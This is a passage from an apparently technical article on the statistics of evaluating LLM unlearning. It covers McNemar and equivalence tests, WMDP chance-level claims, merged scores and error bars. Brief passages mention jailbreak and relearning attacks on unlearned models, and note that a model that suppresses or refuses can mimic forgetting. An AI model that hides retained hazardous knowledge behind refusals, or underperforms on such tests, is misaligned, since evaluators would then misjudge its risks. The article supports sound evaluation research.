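Here z is 37/√157, or 3.0. The exact version, which calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven in 157 coin tosses, gives a p-value of about 0.004. If the models had agreed less often, with 285 questions that only the higher-scoring model got right and 248 that only the other did, the scores would still be 397 and 360, but the p-value would be about 0.12. Readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only total scores.

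McNemar's test looks for a difference, so it can't establish that two models are equivalent or that either one is close to chance. It also requires one result per question. An evaluator who has shown the options in four orders can average the probabilities across orders and use the resulting answer, or count a question as right only if the model gets it right every time. Hanna and Feng also work question by question when they compare each of their answering methods with ordinary prompting. Because they make many comparisons, they apply the Holm correction, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni.

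*K-Bench* uses McNemar's test to judge unlearning methods. It plants invented personal details, such as dates of birth, and asks an AI agent about them with and without the unlearning method in place. A query counts as a leak if the detail appears anywhere in the agent's answer, written reasoning, tool use or other visible output. Each main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B uses three random seeds with 200 queries each. The protocol pools the resulting 600 pairs and applies the exact test to the discordant ones.

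The researchers fixed this plan before running the evaluation. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and apply it separately to the details the model should forget and those it should keep. A method gets credit for forgetting only if it significantly reduces leaks, so a small sample makes success harder to claim. The researchers don't treat every non-significant result as no effect. In one comparison of 120 queries, adding random noise to a model's internal activity lowered the leak rate from 37.5% to 30.8%, with a p-value of 0.32. They labelled this result ambiguous because the drop was larger than 5 points.

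Whether the 600 pairs are independent depends on what the seeds change. K-Bench uses greedy decoding, so if all three seeds asked the same 200 queries, the second and third runs would mostly repeat the first. Across 36 pairs of the benchmark's own runs with matching settings, the leak rate differed by a median of only 0.5 points (a net change of one query in 200) and at most 4 points (eight queries in 200).

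Pooling reruns that give the same answers would exaggerate the evidence. Suppose 20 of the 200 queries are discordant, 14 in favour of the unlearning method and 6 against it. The exact p-value is 0.12. Counting the same queries three times adds no information, but it changes the counts to 42 and 18 and lowers the p-value to about 0.003.

The problem is much smaller if each seed draws its own queries. The main experiments have 3,200 possible queries, four for each of the 800 people to forget, so random samples of 200 for any two seeds would share only about a dozen. Some dependence would remain, because the 600 queries would concern only about 430 people, and a method that detects a person's name may suppress all four details together.

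One K-Bench experiment uses more realistic records for 249 people and asks only for their dates of birth. Its Llama-3.1-8B results are based on 360 pairs, so at least 111 pairs must repeat a question the agent has already been asked. The repetition doesn't affect the experiment's main finding, because one method cut the leak rate from 99.4% to zero, which would be overwhelming evidence even from a third of the pairs. It could change the conclusion if the result were borderline.

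The evaluator can fix this by combining each query's runs across seeds into one result, such as the majority outcome, before running McNemar's test, or by resampling queries and keeping all the runs of a query together. K-Bench already treats the query as the unit when it calculates confidence intervals for its leak rates, so its significance test could do the same.

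## What published unlearning results report and leave out

Without question-by-question results, readers have only the reported score and the authors' description of it. That description can be stronger than the score supports, and WMDP itself is an early example.

### From "near random" to "random chance"

Li and colleagues report that after unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on biology and 24.9% on cybersecurity, and the larger Yi-34B scored 30.9% and 29.2%. The early version of their paper describes both models' results as "near random accuracy".

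Li and colleagues also announced the benchmark on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. There they dropped the word "near" and wrote that CUT "reduces model performance on WMDP questions to random chance". They repeated this in a caption and gave no scores. Only Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fits the stronger claim. The other three scores are between 3.9 and 5.3 standard errors above 25%.

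The announcement also makes a stronger claim than the paper about jailbreaking, which means using specially designed prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The paper's experiment used one biology question and one cybersecurity question. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer both in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The paper calls this a qualitative experiment, but the announcement says that "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". With no successes in two attempts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the attack's success rate runs from 0% to 84%.

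The private set consisted of 122 biology questions that were more dangerous than the public ones. If a model got 37 of them right, or 30%, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 23% to 39%. The paper reports "similar accuracy" on the private and public questions and concludes that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The announcement claims that unlearning "successfully removes model knowledge" on both sets, but 122 questions are too few to establish this for the private set. The announcement also omits the four CUT scores, although they would take only one line.

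### Chance-level claims in later papers

Searching unlearning papers from 2025 and 2026 for phrases such as "random chance", "near-random" or "chance level" turns up more claims of this kind. The search misses papers that describe similar scores in other words, so it can't show how common any practice is. A few papers that report scores close to 25% as plain accuracies are useful for comparison.

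*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds a training step after unlearning to make the forgotten material harder to relearn. In the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, this step "collapses three methods toward the 0.25 chance level". These scores are on MMLU, a broad academic exam that unlearning should not affect, so a score near chance is a bad result here. According to *ICCU* (2026), MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so these scores are much more precise than any on WMDP.

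*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The paper reports that Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. In *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues introduce EUA, which trains a model to become less confident on forgotten material and to refuse when its confidence is low. They report biology and cybersecurity accuracies separately. Feng and colleagues quote an earlier finding that an RMU model scored 29.9% on biology.

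The table applies the same tests to all of these scores. The margins come from the calculator formula for the smallest passing margin.

| Result | Description | Score | Questions | z against 25% | Smallest passing margin | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: CUT, Zephyr-7B, biology | "near random accuracy" | 29.3% | 1,520 | 3.9 | 6.2 points | Not shown |
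| CUT, Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Same | 24.9% | 2,225 | −0.1 | 1.6 points | Yes |
| CUT, Yi-34B, biology | Same | 30.9% | 1,520 | 5.3 | 7.8 points | Not shown |
| CUT, Yi-34B, cybersecurity | Same | 29.2% | 2,225 | 4.6 | 5.8 points | Not shown |
| *Crossing the Margin Cliff*: SAMNPO, MMLU | "toward the 0.25 chance level" | 25.6% | About 14,000 | 1.6 | 1.2 points | Yes |
| RMU, MMLU | Same | 26.8% | About 14,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 points | Yes |
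| CRNPO, MMLU | Same | 28.7% | About 14,000 | 10.1 | 4.3 points | Yes |
| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*: cybersecurity | Plain accuracy | 26.5% | 1,987 | 1.5 | 3.1 points | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues: EUA, biology | Plain accuracy | 25.7% | 1,273 | 0.6 | 2.7 points | Yes |
| EUA, cybersecurity | Plain accuracy | 27.4% | 1,987 | 2.5 | 4.1 points | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues: RMU, biology | Plain accuracy | 29.9% | 1,273 | 4.0 | 7.0 points | Not shown |

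In this small group, whether a score is described as near random is a poor guide to whether it passes. Three of the four scores that Li and colleagues call near random fail at a margin of 5 points, while three of the four reported as plain accuracies pass. These results assume that the questions are independent and that 25% is the right reference, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* give reason to doubt the second assumption. None of these scores would pass at a margin of 1 point.

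"Toward" is a fair word for the change in MMLU scores because it indicates the direction without claiming that the models reached chance. By contrast, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) describes its hazardous-knowledge accuracy in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as "close to the chance-level regime". The evidence required to support that description differs by subject. At a margin of 5 points, any biology score between about 21.9% and 27.8% passes, but a chemistry score has to lie between 23.5% and 26.0% because there are only 408 questions.

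Some papers also claim more than chance-level accuracy. *Unlearners Can Lie* describes accuracy on WMDP as reflecting "whether the model has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge", although the score can't distinguish forgetting from suppression. *Leak@$k$*, which added an apology as a fifth option, concludes that NPO "effectively removes target knowledge" on WMDP. It bases this on the model's preference for the apology and on written answers that mask the sensitive details or turn into gibberish. A model that still had the knowledge but had learned to refuse could choose the apology just as often.

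### The same method with different scores

Published results differ on how close RMU brings Zephyr-7B to chance on biology. The final WMDP paper reports 31.2%, Feng and colleagues quote 29.9%, and Yang and colleagues report 25.6% from a newer implementation. The highest and lowest differ by 5.6 points, about three standard errors even if we treat them as scores on separate exams. Only the lowest passes an equivalence test against chance with a margin of 5 points.

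The 25.6% model may have gone through more aggressive unlearning, because its MMLU accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 58.5% for the original. If a later paper cites one of these scores as RMU's result, that score describes only one checkpoint, with particular settings and a particular loss of general ability.

The scoring method can determine whether the same model appears to perform at chance. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that puts an optimised string of text in front of every biology question. The attacked model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they scored the text of its answers. A paper that reported only the second figure might reasonably describe accuracy as near chance after the attack.

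Rounding can also affect whether a model passes. In a table on compressed models, Fan and colleagues report WMDP accuracies of 0.28 for NPO and 0.27 for RMU. If these cover all 1,273 biology questions, any score that rounds to 0.27 passes with a 5-point margin. The highest passing score is 27.8%, but 0.28 could mean anything from 27.5% to 28.5%, so readers would need a third decimal to tell whether NPO passes.

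### Merging biology and cybersecurity

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, go further and combine the two subjects into one number. Their method blends the weights of several models, which saves the cost of tuning an unlearning method again and again. The main text describes the combined WMDP score as a harmonic mean, but an appendix describes it as a root mean square:

merged score = √((b² + c²)/2)

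where b is biology accuracy and c is cybersecurity accuracy.

*Distinguishable Deletion* has the same first author and apparently reuses the results for five of the same methods, but it reports each subject separately, so readers can check which formula was used.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Root mean square | Harmonic mean | Published merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 27.39% | 26.57% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
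| NPO | 26.47% | 30.67% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| SimNPO | 26.17% | 31.63% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 29.0% |
| WGA | 26.52% | 28.83% | 27.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| SatImp | 25.45% | 29.64% | 27.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% |

The root mean square reproduces all five scores and the harmonic mean only one. (Neither reproduces the score for the original model. The separate accuracies give a root mean square of 53.5%, but the published score is 52.8%.)

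All five methods pass an equivalence test on biology at a margin of 5 points, but only GradDiff also passes on cybersecurity. This difference isn't visible in the merged scores. SatImp's merged score of 27.6% looks fairly close to chance, yet its cybersecurity accuracy is 4.6 points above chance. When a method's scores on each subject are unpublished, a merged score of 26.0% could mean 26% on both subjects, or 21% on biology and about 30% on cybersecurity.

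A merged score also isn't a share of questions answered correctly, so the binomial intervals don't apply to it. A reader can calculate an approximate standard error from its two parts, which for NPO is about 0.8 points. If the parts aren't reported, the reader can't calculate this exactly, even with the number of questions.

The root mean square is useful for ranking methods because it gives extra weight to the higher of the two accuracies, so a method can't easily make up for failing to forget one subject by forgetting the other very well. A harmonic mean would give extra weight to the lower accuracy and so favour uneven forgetting. But comparing the results with 25% requires both accuracies, which a paper must already have to compute a merged score.

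The paper's percentage improvements are also hard to relate to chance. It reports that blending reduces GradDiff's merged score by 3.6%, from 27.0% to 26.0%. That percentage measures progress toward a score of zero. Relative to chance (25%), the same change roughly halves the excess, from 2 points to 1.

### What the error bars measure

A ± after an accuracy can refer to several kinds of uncertainty. *Distinguishable Deletion* reports ± values of 1.3 to 2.0 points for its unlearned models' WMDP scores. These can't be standard errors over questions, because the values are larger for cybersecurity than for biology, even though the cybersecurity test has more questions. The MMLU values are also too large, at 2.2 to 2.7 points, when the standard error over 14,000 questions is about 0.4. The ± probably describes variation between training runs.

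*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its error bars are standard deviations over five random seeds. As the researchers unlearned more material, accuracy fell from about 0.75 to below 0.5, and they argue that this decline is not due to random variation or evaluation noise. Consistent results across seeds are good evidence that the decline is not due to luck in training. But if every run used the same questions, the error bars would not reflect luck in the choice of questions.

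The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to report together. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), which isn't about unlearning, gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points for a single run on 3,842 questions, next to standard deviations over three seeds. A claim about an unlearning method needs both. If R runs answer the same questions, a rough standard error for their average is

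√(SE² + s²/R)

where SE is the standard error over questions and s is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose the ± of 1.5 points on EUA's biology score is a standard deviation over three runs. The standard error over questions is 1.2 points, so the combined one is about 1.5, and the smallest passing margin grows from 2.7 points to about 3.1. With only three runs, s is itself very uncertain, so a careful analysis would widen the margin further.

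Some papers report intervals for one measure but not for the one readers would compare with chance. Fan and colleagues have models write free-form answers, and a separate model judges whether each response implies the correct answer. They calculate 95% intervals by resampling the examples 1,000 times. RMU's responses implied the correct answer 16% of the time (interval 14% to 18%) and NPO's 2% of the time (1% to 3%). The paper's table on compressed models gives no intervals for multiple-choice accuracy, although the same resampling would produce them.

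RMU and NPO both score near 25% on the multiple-choice exam, only about 1 point apart, but they differ by 14 points on written answers. NPO's low figure is partly due to broken output, since Fan and colleagues show it answering one question with a repeated fragment of text.

### Reporting that lets readers check

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) covers several of the problems that a single accuracy score hides. It describes a multimodal model's accuracy on the forget set as "close to four-way chance". The researchers told the model to output one of the four letters, so it couldn't lower its score by refusing. They showed each question with its options in all four cyclic orders. To check for avoidance, they recorded how often the correct answer ranked last among the four options, as well as how often it ranked first.

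The weakness of this analysis is that it uses only 120 questions. In a single order, no score could pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. With all 480 answers from the four orders, scores between about 23% and 26% would pass, but only if the answers were independent.

Publishing the results for each question lets readers do their own analysis. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) links to accuracies for individual cybersecurity questions, sorted by how easily an attack could raise them. The researchers suspected that a model can guess some answers from their length. The correct answer was the longest option for 11 of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but for only 1 of the other 7.

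Those percentages correspond to 11 of 21 questions and 1 of 7. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without relying on a normal curve, gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference could easily be luck. The suspicion may still be right, because the longest-answer rule works well on WMDP's biology questions. The paper reports the counts, so readers can see how weak this evidence is.

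Easley and Farquhar estimate that perfectly targeted unlearning would leave accuracy near 30%. They note that this estimate is conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be more basic and the model may do better on them than they assumed. They also report ending a training run when the model's error on harmless text passes a fixed limit, beyond which its output tends to become nonsense or repeated words.

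Without a check on general ability, a low score on the forget questions may only show that the model is broken. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearned Zephyr-7B model had a general accuracy of only 26.3%. After a relearning attack, which trains the model further to bring back forgotten material, general accuracy rose to 54.5% and accuracy on the forget questions rose by 16.5 points. The paper concludes that the attack partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge.

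Papers can also do more with an attack that fails. "The attack recovered no knowledge" has the same flaw as "not significantly different from chance", but an interval for the change in accuracy shows how much recovery the data rule out. Suppose an attack on a 1,273-question exam turns 30 wrong answers into right ones and 30 right answers into wrong ones. The net change is zero, with a standard error of

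√(30 + 30)/1,273 ≈ 0.6 points

so the 95% interval is plus or minus about 1.2 points. The authors could then report that this attack raised true accuracy by at most about 1.2 points. On a 100-question exam with 5 changes in each direction, the limit would be about 6.2 points. Neither limit applies to a stronger attack.

### When informal reporting is enough

Authors can reasonably use "near chance" as a loose description, not a test result, when the score is easy to find and the argument doesn't depend on the phrase. *TRIAGE*, for example, describes two other Zephyr-7B models as having "near-chance forget accuracy" and finds that relearning raised their accuracy by 27.8 and 26.9 points. That would be a serious failure whether the models started at 25% or 31%. Using the phrase loosely is much harder to defend in the WMDP announcement, which gives no scores and presents random chance as the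 main result.

In many papers, the important finding is the size of the drop in accuracy. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%. The 95% interval for that 36.2-point drop is about ±3.3 points, even if we treat the two scores as independent. CUT removed about 89% of the model's original advantage over chance, and we can call that a large effect without an equivalence test.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much knowledge remains, though. Li and colleagues argue that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This inference depends on the final score, because a model that started at 90% could lose 36 points and still answer most of the questions correctly.

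Showing that one method beats another requires evidence of a difference, but not of equivalence to chance. In *UnlearningSoup*, the faster version of blending lowered the merged WMDP score for all seven methods, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Each merged score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so no single improvement is convincing without the paired, question-by-question results. Improvement on all seven is more persuasive, but the seven results aren't independent, because all the models started from Zephyr-7B and answered the same questions.

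Other results in the same comparison are much clearer. Blending raised GradDiff's MMLU accuracy from 44.4% to 49.3%, a gain of about eight standard errors on 14,000 questions, and cut computing time by 63%. The paper's main claim, that blending reduces the computing time needed for tuning, doesn't depend on how close any of the models came to 25%.
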